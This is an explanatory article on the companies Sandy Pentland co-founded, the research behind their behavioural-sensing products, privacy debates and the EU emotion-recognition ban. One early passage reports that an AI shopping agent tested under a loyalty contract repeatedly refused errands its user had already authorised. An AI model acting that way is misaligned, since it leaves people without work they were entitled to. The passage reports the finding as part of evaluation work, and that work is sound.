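# The companies Alex "Sandy" Pentland co-founded: Cogito, Ginger.io, Sense Networks, Endor and others

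## From Pentland's laboratory to a group of companies

Alex "Sandy" Pentland (born 1951) is an American computer scientist who for many years led the Human Dynamics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. From about 2006, he and people from his group helped start companies to sell what the group had learned about behavioural sensing. This means using data recorded by devices to infer what people do, feel or will do, rather than asking them. Cogito built software that analyses voices on customer-service calls. Ginger.io began by tracking how patients used their phones. Humanyze put sensors in office name badges, while Sense Networks and Endor made predictions from records of where people went and what they bought.

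Pentland earned his doctorate at MIT in 1982 and joined its faculty in 1986. According to the MIT Media Lab's profile *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland*, he has advised more than 80 doctoral students, about a quarter of whom went on to found companies. He is now a fellow at Stanford University, where he is principal investigator of the Loyal Agents Initiative, a project with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports on AI agents that shop, negotiate or switch services for a person. The central risk, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, is that a vendor or platform may tune the agent to serve itself. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the initiative, Greenwood (2026) turned loyalty into contract terms that a tester can check, such as a ban on letting a seller's commission shape a recommendation unless the agent discloses the commission. A small OpenAI model working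 under such a contract met the standard in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. One recurring fault was refusing errands the user had already authorised.

### Three lines of research

Pentland traces the oldest idea behind the companies to a series of bad meetings in India in 2001, when he was launching Media Lab Asia. The directors kept misunderstanding one another although, as he recalled in MIT News' *Watch your tone*, "the words were all good". He set out to measure delivery rather than content. He calls hard-to-fake cues in how people speak and move, such as pace, emphasis and mimicry, "honest signals". To record them, his group built the sociometer, a name badge with sensors that log the wearer's movement and speech patterns during conversations. *Sensible Organizations* (Olguín Olguín, Waber and colleagues, 2009) describes badges that measure face-to-face interaction, time spent in conversation,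 proximity to other people and physical activity. The badges can show, for example, that one person interrupted often and talked for most of a meeting, without recording any words. MIT News reports that the group predicted the outcomes of encounters such as job interviews with 70 to 80 percent accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right.

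Pentland's work moved from badges to phones with reality mining, which means finding patterns of behaviour in data from mobile phones and other sensors. The plainest example is road traffic. Pentland (2009), in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, describes how the GPS positions of drivers' phones give a minute-by-minute picture of traffic flow, which software can use to forecast jams before they become serious. Nobody has to fill in a survey, and the drivers need not know that they are contributing. He also notes that governments in countries such as India were using phone networks to track terrorists, so it was clear from the start that the method could follow particular people.

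Social physics, the most ambitious of the three, is a programme for describing and predicting group behaviour with mathematical regularities found in data. An early example in the 2009 chapter plots British regions by the diversity of their residents' communications and by an index of deprivation that combines income, education and access to health care. Pentland read the pattern as a way to find "information ghettos" faster than a census could. The plot cannot show whether narrow contacts keep a place poor or poverty narrows people's contacts. That distinction matters for deciding what help to send, though it may not matter much for deciding where to send it. In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland gave the programme's underlying principle, that big data is valuable because it records what people do instead of what they believe.

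Parts of the 2009 chapter read almost like a prospectus. Pentland wrote that reality mining studies had already shown that the method could screen for depression, infer quality of life and build financial indexes for neighbourhoods. The only source he cited for this claim was his own 2008 book, *Honest Signals*. Cogito and Ginger.io took up mental health, while companies working with location data pursued financial uses.

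### Who founded what

Sources disagree on founding dates, partly because a company's first project, incorporation and launch can fall in different years. MIT News puts Cogito's launch in 2007, when Joshua Feast, then a business student at MIT, took a class with Pentland. The IT History Society gives 2006 and lists Feast alone as founder. Sources give both 2003 and 2006 for Sense Networks. According to the trade association BIIA, its founders began in 2003 and incorporated in early 2006.

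Sources differ on when Humanyze, which called itself Sociometric Solutions until 2015, began and who founded it. MIT News' *Moneyball for business* traces it to a 2007 study in which the group put 22 prototype badges on staff at a German bank. Its founders incorporated it in October 2010, but Humanyze gives its founding year as 2011. The MIT Media Lab profile *Benjamin Waber* credits the company to three graduate students, whereas MIT News lists Pentland as a fourth co-founder and the company's scientific advisor. The two accounts are consistent if the students ran the business and Pentland advised it.

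Pentland's role at Ginger.io is the least certain of the five. Xconomy's *Ginger.io Raises $1.7M for Mobile Health IT* names Anmol Madan, who earned his doctorate at the Media Lab, as a co-founder and describes the firm as a spin-off from Pentland's research group, but it gives Pentland no title. The MIT Media Lab lists Ginger.io among "more recent spin-off companies", which doesn't specify his role either. The table therefore records his role there more cautiously than at the other four.

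| Company | Founded | Co-founders | Pentland's role | Signal | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense Networks | 2003, incorporated 2006 | Greg Skibiski, Pentland, Tony Jebara, Christine Lemke | Co-founder | Phone location | Advertisers and their agencies | YP bought it in 2014; Verve bought its software in 2017 |
| Cogito | 2006 or 2007 | Joshua Feast, Pentland | Co-founder | Voices on calls; phone use in its health app | Companies with call centres; public grants for the health work | Verint bought it in 2024 |
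| Humanyze | 2010 or 2011 | Ben Waber, Daniel Olguín Olguín, Taemie Kim, Pentland | Co-founder and scientific advisor | Badges, later e-mail and door-card records | Employers | Dropped the badge as a commercial product; went on selling workplace analysis |
| Ginger.io | About 2011 | Anmol Madan and others | Head of the research group it came from | Phone use | Health-care providers and drug companies at first | Merged with Headspace in 2021 |
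| Endor | 2014 | Yaniv Altshuler, Pentland | Co-founder | Purchase and other transaction records | Businesses that hold customer records | Issued its own cryptocurrency token in 2018 |

None of these companies became a giant. Cogito had raised about $150 million, according to Mitchell (2024), in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*. Verint, which sells software to call centres, bought it for $38.2 million, plus up to $23.2 million if it met performance targets, according to Call Centre Helper's *Verint Has Acquired Cognito to Advance AI-Driven CX*, which cites Verint's quarterly filing. Even with the full bonus, the price was about two fifths of the money invested. That is a poor return, but it doesn't show whether the software could read a voice. Cogito's technology has since changed owners again. The investment firm Thoma Bravo agreed in August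 2025 to buy Verint at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Financing for Thoma Bravo's Acquisition of Verint* (2025), and Verint has announced that the purchase is complete. Sense Networks raised much less than Cogito, with roughly $9 million in venture funding before its sale to YP, according to the trade publication AdExchanger.

Pentland also co-founded Thasos Group, which gathered anonymous data to chart "the ebb and flow of people, and thus their money", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by MIT News. Of his companies, it is the most similar to Sense Networks.

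Pentland's role in other companies linked to him is less clear. An MIT Media Lab profile lists recent spin-offs including Wise Systems, which plans delivery routes, Akoya and Sila Money in finance, Array Insights in medical data and Prosperia in social services. Among older ventures that Pentland's lab "co-founded or incubated", it includes Alibaba's advertising arm and the authentication technology behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. "Incubated" can mean anything from helping to start a firm to giving it office space, and "spin-off" is just as vague, so the profile is evidence of the laboratory's reach but gives little information about Pentland's personal stake. He has worked with established companies as an adviser, sitting on advisory boards at Google, AT&T and Nissan and joining the board of Telefónica Dynamic Insights, the Spanish telephone company's data business.

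### The New Deal on Data

All of these businesses depended on records that ordinary people generated but others usually held. Pentland proposed a New Deal on Data, under which people would hold and control the data about them and could delete or share it. FutureScot dates the idea to 2007, when he took it to the World Economic Forum. He set it out in full in his 2009 chapter for one of the Forum's reports.

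Pentland started from English common law, under which owning something means having the rights to possess, use and dispose of it. Applied to data, the right of possession would make a company something like a Swiss bank, where a person opens an account, anonymously if possible, and can take the contents out at any time. The right of use means that the company must explain each use in plain language, get the person's agreement beforehand and regularly remind them of their right to leave. The right of disposal means that the owner may destroy the data or move it elsewhere. Pentland also argued that policy should encourage the pooling of huge amounts of anonymous data for the common good, for instance to spot outbreaks of disease early.

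Pooling personal data is hard to reconcile with individual ownership of it. If every use needs consent, people can stay out of the pool, and those who do may differ from those who join. The pool is also safe only while its data stay anonymous. Location trails are hard to keep anonymous, because a few known places and times may be enough to re-identify someone whose name has been removed. Pentland knew of the risk. In *From Beavers to Smart Cars to Ivory Coast with Sandy Pentland* (2013), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he favoured two kinds of store: a freely available commons of anonymised data, and personal accounts under individual control. He called such designs "good, not perfect" and the situation at the time "the terrible".

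Pentland sold behavioural analysis, yet he argued for rules that could cut off his supply of data, partly because he expected worse without them. In a Harvard Business Review interview, reposted on bobmorris.biz as *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility*, he said that if nobody settles who owns the data, consumers will revolt and regulators will step in. The 2009 chapter describes the opposite risk, that companies will lock their data away and neither researchers nor the public will be able to use them. Either outcome would hurt a small analytics firm. Pentland also hoped for a market in which people would trade their data for money or services, which would first require settling who owns the data.

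Pentland's commercial ties were public. In the 2009 chapter, he thanks his colleagues at Sense Networks and includes two of the company's maps of San Francisco. When he made his case in *Why I'm calling for a New Deal on Data*, on a Telefónica blog, he was working with Telefónica on trials of the idea, including one in Trento, Italy. These ties don't make the proposal insincere. Rules that require consent for everything and allow complete withdrawal would have been expensive for an advertising company to follow, so an industry lobbyist would have been unlikely to draft them.

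The New Deal's effect is harder to judge. In Huang's *MIT Media Lab's Sandy Pentland on the Future of Our Big-Data Society*, Pentland himself linked it to a consumer data bill of rights put forward in the United States and to a declaration by the European Union's justice commissioner. His employer, the MIT Media Lab, says that the Davos discussions he co-led resulted in the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation. The GDPR gives people rights to see, erase and move their data, which resemble parts of his scheme, but it does not make them owners of it. It also grew out of European data protection law that is older than the New Deal.

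### Zuboff's objection

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, thinks it is a mistake to focus on ownership. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that technology companies take records of human experience as raw material, use them to predict behaviour, and then steer behaviour so that the predictions come true. She calls the power to do this instrumentarian. Those who hold it do not care what people think so long as they act as required. Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, recounts that Zuboff gives a whole chapter to Pentland, calls him "something of a high priest" of this power, and compares him with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who held that behaviour is what an outsider can observe and that a planner can improve it by rearranging people's surroundings. Zuboff draws five principles from the comparison: behaviour for the greater good,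 plans in place of politics, social pressure for harmony, applied utopianism and the death of individuality. She worries that nobody asks whose good the first principle serves.

The nearest thing to a reply from Pentland is what he has said elsewhere. He told FutureScot that individual citizens lose out when large organisations take control, and that aggregated, anonymous data about neighbourhoods would let the public check whether governments were doing the right thing. The 2009 chapter had already warned that the new tools could make George Orwell's all-controlling state a reality, and it favoured analysing groups over individuals. This answers the complaint about who holds the data, but does much less to answer the complaint about steering. A person could own every record about themselves and still work in an office that managers had rearranged, using everyone's pooled records, to change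 how people behave. Group-level analysis does not help, because Zuboff thinks the purpose of social physics is to tune groups.

Scholars have also criticised Zuboff's case. Hafermalz recognises the ideology Zuboff describes in the way vendors pitch workplace analytics to managers, but doubts that the technology is as powerful as the book implies. Zuboff relies heavily on companies' publicity, and Hafermalz asks why employees could not take off or manipulate their badges. Hafermalz adds that critics who accept the vendors' boasts may help them to sell. Breckenridge (2020), also reviewing the book, complains of "overblown claims". In *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics* (2023), the philosopher Mathias Risse discusses both Zuboff and Pentland and argues that rights, even human rights, are not enough for a good digital society, which also needs strong democracy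 and a theory of fair distribution. If that is correct, the New Deal is incomplete even by its own standards, because it gives people a claim over their own records but no say in what others build from the pooled data.

Hafermalz's doubt matters most for judging the companies, because much of the dispute depends on a factual question. A product that predicts badly cannot influence people much, though it can still do harm if a manager or an insurer trusts it. The first question about each company is therefore whether its product works, meaning whether its inferences beat a simple guess and whether anyone outside the company has checked. The second is who benefits, since the buyer was usually an employer, a health-care business or an advertiser rather than the person measured. The third is who controls the data, including whether the people measured could see, withhold or delete their data,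 as the New Deal demands, and whether they kept those rights when the company was sold.

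## Reading voices at work: Cogito and Humanyze

Cogito and Humanyze both sold employers a way to measure how people talk at work. Cogito analysed live phone calls, and Humanyze analysed contact between colleagues across an organisation. Cogito based its pitch on the honest-signals experiments, which MIT News credits with 70 to 80 percent accuracy for job interviews, investment pitches and second dates, though the claims in the original papers are more modest.

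### The experiments behind the 70 to 80 percent

Anmol Madan, who later co-founded Ginger.io, studied speed dating as a master's student under Pentland. In *Thin Slices of Interest* (2005), he analysed 60 five-minute dates among singles from the MIT and Harvard community. After each date, both people answered yes or no to whether they were attracted, wanted to stay in touch as friends, and wanted to stay in touch for business. Software calculated four kinds of measure from each recording. Activity was how much a person talked, and engagement was how far one person's turn-taking influenced the other's. Mirroring was the number of quick exchanges of very short utterances, such as "OK?" and "OK!". Stress was how much the sound of the voice varied.

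A simple classifier using these measures predicted with 71 percent accuracy whether a woman was attracted. Madan tested it by cross-validation, fitting the classifier to some of the dates and trying it on the rest. But Madan had picked the features using regressions on the same data, so the test dates had already influenced the classifier. Accuracy on new couples would probably have been lower.

The thesis abstract reports 75 to 80 percent accuracy for a more complex type of classifier, but in the detailed results only the two questions about friendship reach 75 percent. For attraction, which is what matters for a second date, accuracy is 70 to 71 percent for women's answers and 62 to 64 percent for men's. The results chapter doesn't compare any of these figures with a simple guess. If seven in ten women turned their dates down, always guessing "no" would predict women's answers about as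 well without using any voice data.

The thesis's claim that speech explained about 40 percent of the variation in answers has a similar problem. The appendix lists 16 speech features. A regression using all of them on 60 dates would, on average, explain about 27 percent of the variation even if every feature were random noise.

In the early study closest to a job interview, *Thin slices of negotiation*, Curhan, Pentland and colleagues paired 112 MBA students to negotiate a job package, including pay. One student in each pair played a vice president and the other a middle manager, and each earned points for the terms they won. The researchers dropped eight pairs for scoring mistakes and two for bad recordings, leaving 46 pairs. Speech in the first five minutes explained 30 percent of the variation in the middle managers' points and 27 percent in the vice presidents'. Middle managers did better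 when they mirrored more and their voices showed less stress, while vice presidents did better when they talked more.

Curhan and colleagues used stepwise regression, which keeps whichever variables fit best, and measured the fit on the same 46 pairs. They did not predict the result of any new negotiation. For earlier research, they equated an average correlation of 0.39 with 70 percent accuracy, using a standard conversion that halves the correlation and adds 50 percentage points. The same conversion would turn their own correlations of 0.54 and 0.52 into 77 and 76 percent, which may explain some of the range in MIT News.

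These reasonable exploratory studies suggest that speaking style carries some information about how a conversation will go, at least among students and young professionals in Boston. They don't establish how accurate a commercial product would be on calls between strangers about insurance. MIT Media Lab's *Is that an Interesting conversation?*, a project page for Madan's work, already listed call centres among the possible users.

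### From a live call to a prompt on the screen

Cogito's software analyzed calls as they happened. According to Xconomy's *Cogito Dials Up $5.5M for Software to Coach Customer Service Reps*, the audio went to Cogito's server, where the software measured pitch, tone, pace and overlapping voices. It also measured long pauses and vocal strain, according to MIT News.

The software then turned these measurements into a judgement about the customer. Fast speech or interruptions might indicate annoyance, and repeated, unusually long pauses might indicate disapproval or confusion. This step is the weakest because the same pauses could come from a confused customer, who needs a clearer explanation, or a disapproving one, who may already understand.

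The agent saw a score for the call on screen, along with alerts about habits such as sounding tense, speaking too fast or interrupting. The software could also show agents when they were building rapport. Supervisors had their own view. Mitchell reports that the version Verint released after buying the company scores every call live and alerts supervisors when to step in or give praise.

Pentland described the product as an aid to the intuition people already use when they listen. Cogito's marketing page *Know What Customers Are Feeling, No Matter What They're Saying* is bolder, promising to detect "the true feelings behind the voice" from more than 200 voice signals. It also advertises a feature that combines the voice score with a transcript, so by then Cogito had moved some way from the original idea of ignoring the words.

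### What the insurer's numbers can show

The best-known evidence for the product is a case study with a large health insurer, whose agents used Cogito on calls with 300,000 members. According to MIT News, members had avoided signing up for useful services because they found the agents too dominating, and agents had spent too long on members who weren't interested. After the agents started using Cogito, enrolment rose 4 percent, call times fell 23 percent and customer engagement rose 25 percent, though MIT News describes no control group.

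A case study like this can show that a big client used the software widely and was pleased with what followed. With so many calls, the changes are unlikely to be random, but they could have other causes, such as a new script, extra training or the time of year. The case study itself contains an obvious alternative explanation for the shorter calls. If agents had been spending too long on uninterested members, ending those calls sooner would lower the average without anyone sounding more empathetic. The engagement figure is even weaker evidence if it came from Cogito's own software, since agents may just have learned to speak in ways that raised the score.

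A call centre is an unusually easy place to run a proper trial, because the company could switch the prompts on for a random half of its agents and compare sales, complaints and repeat calls. No independent group seems to have published such a trial of Cogito. The newer figures also come from the seller, Verint. It reports $79 million in benefits at a telecoms company that cut 30 seconds from its calls while selling more, and a 16 percent rise at a health plan in a survey score for how likely customers are to recommend it. Verint gives no comparison group for either result.

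Cogito's founders talked about empathy, but in one project on the company's website, an insurer matched 15,000 calls to sales records to find vocal signs that a customer was receptive to a sales pitch. Cogito said it was too early to report results. If the method worked, it would help the insurer sell more policies, whether or not customers needed them.

### From health grants to Verint

Cogito started in health care. Before its first large investment, it had raised $2 million from angel investors, $1.25 million in venture debt and more than $5 million in grants, according to Xconomy. The grants, from funders including the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported an app for monitoring mental health. Joshua Feast, Cogito's chief executive, argued that this work had helped prove the technology for customer service. His argument is only partly convincing,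 because spotting a change in one patient over several weeks differs from judging a stranger's mood within a few minutes.

Cogito turned to call centres when it raised $5.5 million in a round led by the investment firm Romulus Capital. Feast said call centres were the larger commercial opportunity. By about 2019, Cogito had raised nearly $100 million and had more than 150 staff, according to Xconomy's *Cogito Raises $20M to Expand Call Center Emotional Intelligence*. Its backers included Goldman Sachs and the venture arms of Salesforce and New York Life. It had also moved the mental-health app into a separate company, CompanionMX, because Feast thought the app "would have been smothered" inside a call-centre business.

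Verint's *Form 10-Q* (2024), the quarterly filing that made the sale public, confirms the $38.2 million cash price and dates the sale to 11 October 2024. Verint valued the possible bonus, which depended on targets running to October 2026, at $13.9 million, for a total of $52.1 million. It attributed $11.5 million of this to the technology and $14.3 million to customer relationships. The largest part was goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. About 50 technology employees came with the deal.

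Verint, which Thoma Bravo has since bought, still sells the product, though not as a separate business. It is now sold as the Coaching Bot, which prompts agents, and the CX/EX Scoring Bot, which scores both the customer's and the employee's experience of each call. When Thoma Bravo announced the purchase, it planned to merge Verint with Calabrio, a company it already owned, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thoma Bravo to acquire contact center software provider Verint for $2B* (2025). Calabrio's software measures the performance of call-centre teams and can track how well chatbots do.

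That last ability may matter more as call-centre employment falls. Feast told Xconomy that people would always want to talk to people and that Cogito was betting on call centres keeping human staff. The bet has not failed, but there are fewer and fewer people to coach. Coaching could become more valuable for the remaining staff if chatbots take the routine questions and leave them with distressed and angry callers. Scoring looks safer than coaching, because a manager can score a conversation whether a person or a machine handled it. Verint is less exposed to this decline than Cogito was, since it also sells software that answers customers automatically.

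### Humanyze and the office badge

Humanyze used the sociometer to measure who talked with whom, and for how long. The badge did not track web use or have GPS. Employers received an analysis of how their organisation communicated, in later years through a web dashboard. The resulting advice was often about rooms and timetables. Two findings were that larger cafeteria tables brought more colleagues into contact than smaller ones, and that letting people take breaks together helped morale and performance.

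This makes Humanyze's basic measurements less contentious than Cogito's. A sensor can record that two people spoke for ten minutes without anyone judging how they felt. An employer's conclusion that more contact will produce better work is doubtful. People who choose large tables may already be more sociable, and productive teams may talk more because they have more to discuss.

Consent is the harder issue. Employees can see a badge and can, in principle, leave it in a drawer. But if a manager asks a whole team to wear one, anyone who refuses is conspicuous, so agreeing is not quite a free choice. The problem became worse when Humanyze replaced the commercial badge with data from e-mail, online meetings and building entry cards. Hafermalz asked why workers could not just take off their badges, but nobody can do an office job without producing these other records, which the employer already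 holds.

Reporting results by group helps protect employees' privacy only if the groups are large. In a team of four, a manager can often guess whose behaviour changed the average. An analysis that uses data from the employer's mail and door systems is also hard to reconcile with Pentland's New Deal on Data, however careful the company is about privacy.

### Whether a voice reveals a feeling

Some of Cogito's alerts need no theory of emotion. Software can tell from timing whether an agent interrupted, about as well as a careful listener can. Judging whether a customer is annoyed is harder, because a loud customer may be upset or may just be on a bad line. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures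 and situations, and even within the same person. *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* (Fisher, 2026) lists accent, dialect, disability and background noise among the things that affect how a caller sounds.

The laboratory's own results partly support the doubters. Madan found that a classifier's accuracy rose to 87.5 percent when it used only one woman's dates. That was seven correct out of eight, too few to show much, but Madan attributed the rise to differences in people's speaking styles. In a separate experiment on how interesting people found a conversation, engagement helped to predict women's ratings but not men's. Curhan and colleagues were not certain whether their stress measure detected deliberate emphasis or involuntary nervousness, though they thought nervousness more likely. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a product that warns agents when they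 sound tense.

On its website, Cogito cites the amount of data behind its product, gathered from many conversations in many places. More data would improve on 60 speed dates, but an agent whose accent is rare in the data might still get the wrong prompt all day. The useful evidence would be error rates broken down by accent and first language, checked by someone outside the company.

Feast argued more convincingly that human supervisors also judge agents imperfectly. Managers can listen to only a small share of calls, and he told Xconomy that many agents are judged on subjective measures and struggle to know whether they are doing a good job. A supervisor may also mistake an unfamiliar accent for rudeness. If software made fewer such mistakes, or if its mistakes were more consistent and therefore easier to spot, agents might be better off. But the case studies don't compare the software's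 accuracy with that of supervisors.

Accurate software would still raise worries about surveillance, and might well increase them. An alert that only the agent sees is coaching, but the same measurement becomes an appraisal once a supervisor has a live score for every call and can see when an agent has a bad ten minutes. Cogito advertised this as a benefit, reporting that sales managers were happy to have "a concrete way to evaluate how their people are performing". Feast replied that clear feedback makes work more satisfying, and some agents may agree. Fisher mentions a survey of 395 American adults in which workers raised concerns about privacy, autonomy and psychological harm, and warns that a tool sold for wellbeing can leave agents performing for an algorithm. Agents probably care more about who sees the score and whether it affects their pay than about how many signals the software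 reads.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and Emexmag reports that the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 did not soften it. The European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban two days after it took effect. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

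Under the guidelines, software may detect that someone has raised their voice but may not infer that an employee is angry, even if it calls the result an "attitude". An alert that an agent is interrupting therefore looks permissible. An alert that the agent sounds tense is much closer to being prohibited, as is any employee score that uses emotion in the voice.

The guidelines name call centres and treat agents and customers very differently. Bundesnetzagentur lists a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, as an example of the banned practice. Tracking customers' emotions in the same way is not banned, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The ban covers employees because the imbalance of power at work makes it hard for them to refuse. Customers can hang up, although few will know that software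 is analysing their voice.

Companies may use such systems to analyse customers, but the Act classes them as high-risk. Fisher reports that the stricter rules for that class will apply from 2 December 2027, while general transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a system aimed at customers may also pick up employees' emotions. Under the guidelines, employers need only avoid tracking employees and have sufficient safeguards. A product like Cogito's, whose purpose was to coach the agent, can't easily meet that condition by ignoring the agent's half of the call, but it could limit itself to pace and interruptions on that side.

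The guidelines also seem to permit emotion analysis for training. The law firm Wiggin reads them as allowing a call centre to analyse employees' emotions solely for training, provided the results don't reach the personnel department. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Act itself contains no such exemption, so a company that relies on it is taking a risk. Even on Wiggin's reading, live emotion scores for supervisors would be hard to defend as training.

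In 2022, before the AI Act became law, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to infer customers' and employees' emotions from their voices, and ordered the bank to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and still found the practice too risky. Companies that avoid the AI Act's ban on a technicality may therefore still be breaking privacy law.

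The AI Act's ban mostly doesn't apply to Humanyze's current business, because counting conversations doesn't involve inferring emotion. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. CMS lists inferring emotions from written text among the uses that remain allowed. The Act therefore stops an employer from using software to judge a worker's mood from their tone on the phone, but it doesn't stop the employer from using software to judge it from the worker's e-mails.

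## Reading phone use for signs of mental illness: Ginger.io

Ginger.io looked for signs of mental illness in how patients moved around, called and texted. Its method came from Anmol Madan's doctoral research at MIT, a reality-mining study of students in one undergraduate residence who carried specially programmed phones. Two papers on the study report 70 participants. Madan's thesis, *Social Evolution*, reports 78, and he later spoke of 80.

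### What the students' phones recorded

Madan, Cebrian and colleagues (2010), in *Social Sensing for Epidimiological Behavior Change*, analysed about ten weeks of the study, from February to April 2009. The phones logged calls and texts. Every six minutes they also scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices, to detect who was near whom, and for Wi-Fi access points, to estimate roughly where the students were. At six each morning the phone displayed six questions, four about physical symptoms, one about stress and one about feeling sad, lonely or depressed. Students earned a dollar for each completed survey, and after three reminders the phone stopped working until they answered.

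Students reported feeling sad, lonely or depressed in 282 of the 2,283 entries in the analysis. Around those days they called and texted less, and they were near a narrower mix of people. Madan and colleagues measured that mix with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a student's Bluetooth contacts that are with a particular person. A student whose contacts are split equally among four people scores 2, compared with 1 for an equal split between two.

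A classifier trained on these measures found 60 to 90 percent of the days with symptoms (its recall), depending on the symptom. Recall means little on its own, because software that flagged every day as symptomatic would find all of them. The two-day windows of data also overlapped by half, so the test days shared information with the training days unless the researchers kept neighbouring days together when they split the data. The labels were students' own reports of their mood rather than diagnoses.

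Madan and colleagues also tried to work out whether students' feelings or their social contact changed first. In several of the strongest links, students reported stress or sadness before their contact with other people changed. If that order is right, asking students how they felt would have given an earlier warning than the sensors did.

The next paper, Madan, Cebrian and colleagues' *Sensing the ‘Health State’ of our Society* (2011), outlined an app that would detect unusual behaviour and alert a nurse or relative. Madan was by then turning the idea into a company with Karan Singh, an MIT business graduate. According to MIT News' *Mental-health monitoring goes mobile*, Pentland co-founded the company with them and stayed on as an adviser. Other accounts are less definite about his role.

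### From a few normal days to an alert

MIT News described the commercial app in 2014. A new patient filled in a short survey about their condition, treatment and health-care provider. The app then relied on passive sensing, collecting data in the background while the patient used the phone as usual. The motion sensor recorded movement, GPS recorded the places the patient visited, and the app logged the frequency and length of calls and the pattern of texts.

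After a few days the app had a record of the patient's routine and began to look for large departures from it. It might notify a patient that they had spoken with two fewer people on Wednesday, which the company took as a sign of isolation, or had travelled 50 percent less on Thursday, which it took as a sign of lethargy. After enough departures, the app alerted the clinic, for instance by turning a green box beside the patient's name red. Someone from the care team would then phone the patient and decide whether they needed to see a doctor. Thousands of patients at more than 25 institutions were using the app, and it had sent several thousand alerts in a few months.

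Comparing patients with themselves is sensible because people's normal levels of activity differ. But a few days is a short time to learn a routine, and it may not include a weekend. If a patient is already depressed when they join, the baseline will reflect their depression, and recovery would look like an anomaly. A holiday or a phone left at home would also change the pattern without any change in mood.

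### An illustrative clinic

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Ginger.io's results. A clinic monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are unwell. The detector has 80 percent sensitivity, or recall, so it flags 80 of the 100. It also has 80 percent specificity, so it leaves 80 percent of the well patients unflagged and wrongly flags the other 20 percent.

| | Unwell | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
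| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 alerts are right, so the detector's precision is 31 percent. It is low because well patients outnumber unwell ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among well patients produces many false alerts.

If each call takes 15 minutes, a nurse needs 65 hours to answer all the alerts and spends 45 of them talking to people who are fine. The alerts still help, because only one in ten calls to patients picked at random would reach someone unwell. A friendly call also does little harm. But a nurse who gets more than two false alarms for every true one may start to respond more slowly, and the 20 unwell patients whose boxes stay green may get less attention than they did before.

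If 300 of the 1,000 patients were unwell, a larger share of the same detector's alerts would be right, at 63 percent. For half of its alerts to be right in the original clinic, its specificity would have to rise to about 91 percent.

### The test at UC Davis

In 2011 Madan told Xconomy that leading health-care providers would want a clinical trial showing "a significantly better outcome". The University of California, Davis, planned a similar trial. MedPath's *Using Mobile Technology to Enhance Early Psychosis Treatment Delivery*, a copy of the trial's registration, says the patients were aged 13 to 30 and either had recently had a first episode of psychosis or were at high risk of one. The researchers would compare Ginger.io's passive data with monthly clinical interviews and use the results to tune the alerts. Clinicians would then rate whether each alert was useful. UC Davis' *Ginger.io*,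 the project's web page, says the app could "change the face of treatment delivery".

The team also planned to compare patients' costs during and after the project with historical averages, to see whether hospital visits and costs fell. This comparison is weak because people often enter such a programme after a crisis, so their costs would tend to fall anyway.

The published results were mainly about questionnaires. Tully, Iosif and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Early Psychosis Treatment Using Smartphone Technology*, report that 76 clients took part for an average of 183 days and completed 77 percent of weekly surveys and 69 percent of daily ones. Their answers tracked clinicians' ratings of psychotic symptoms, depression and anxiety. Tully and colleagues don't name the app, but the clinic, the 14-month limit and several of the researchers match the Ginger.io project. The abstract of the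 journal paper, Niendam, Tully and colleagues' *Enhancing early psychosis treatment using smartphone technology* (2018), reaches the same conclusion. Neither abstract gives results for movement, calls, texts or the alerts.

In a follow-up at four clinics, the group sent surveys through a different app, from the company LifeData. *A Mobile Health Platform for Clinical Monitoring in Early Psychosis* (Kumar, Tully and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 61 clients, who were not paid for answering, completed only about 40 percent of the surveys. The low completion rate is a good argument for passive sensing, since a questionnaire can match a clinician's rating only while patients keep filling it in.

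### Cogito's phone app

Cogito built a similar app alongside its call-centre software, using voice recordings as well as phone data. In April 2013 it was running a DARPA-funded trial on volunteers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder and other conditions when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. Over the next two weeks, according to company figures in MIT News, survey participation fell by roughly half, which Cogito thought might reflect withdrawal linked to PTSD. Volunteers who answered reported a 14 percent increase in the severity of attitudes and behaviours linked with depression and PTSD.

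Both figures come from surveys, so they aren't evidence about the sensors. People may have stopped answering because they were distressed, or because there was a manhunt in their city. The 14 percent figure covers only people who kept answering, and they may have been coping better or worse than those who stopped. Cogito said it hoped to publish a fuller paper. In December 2015 it began a project with the US Department of Veterans Affairs to detect signs of PTSD in returning soldiers, though it had not yet developed the feedback for patients and care teams.

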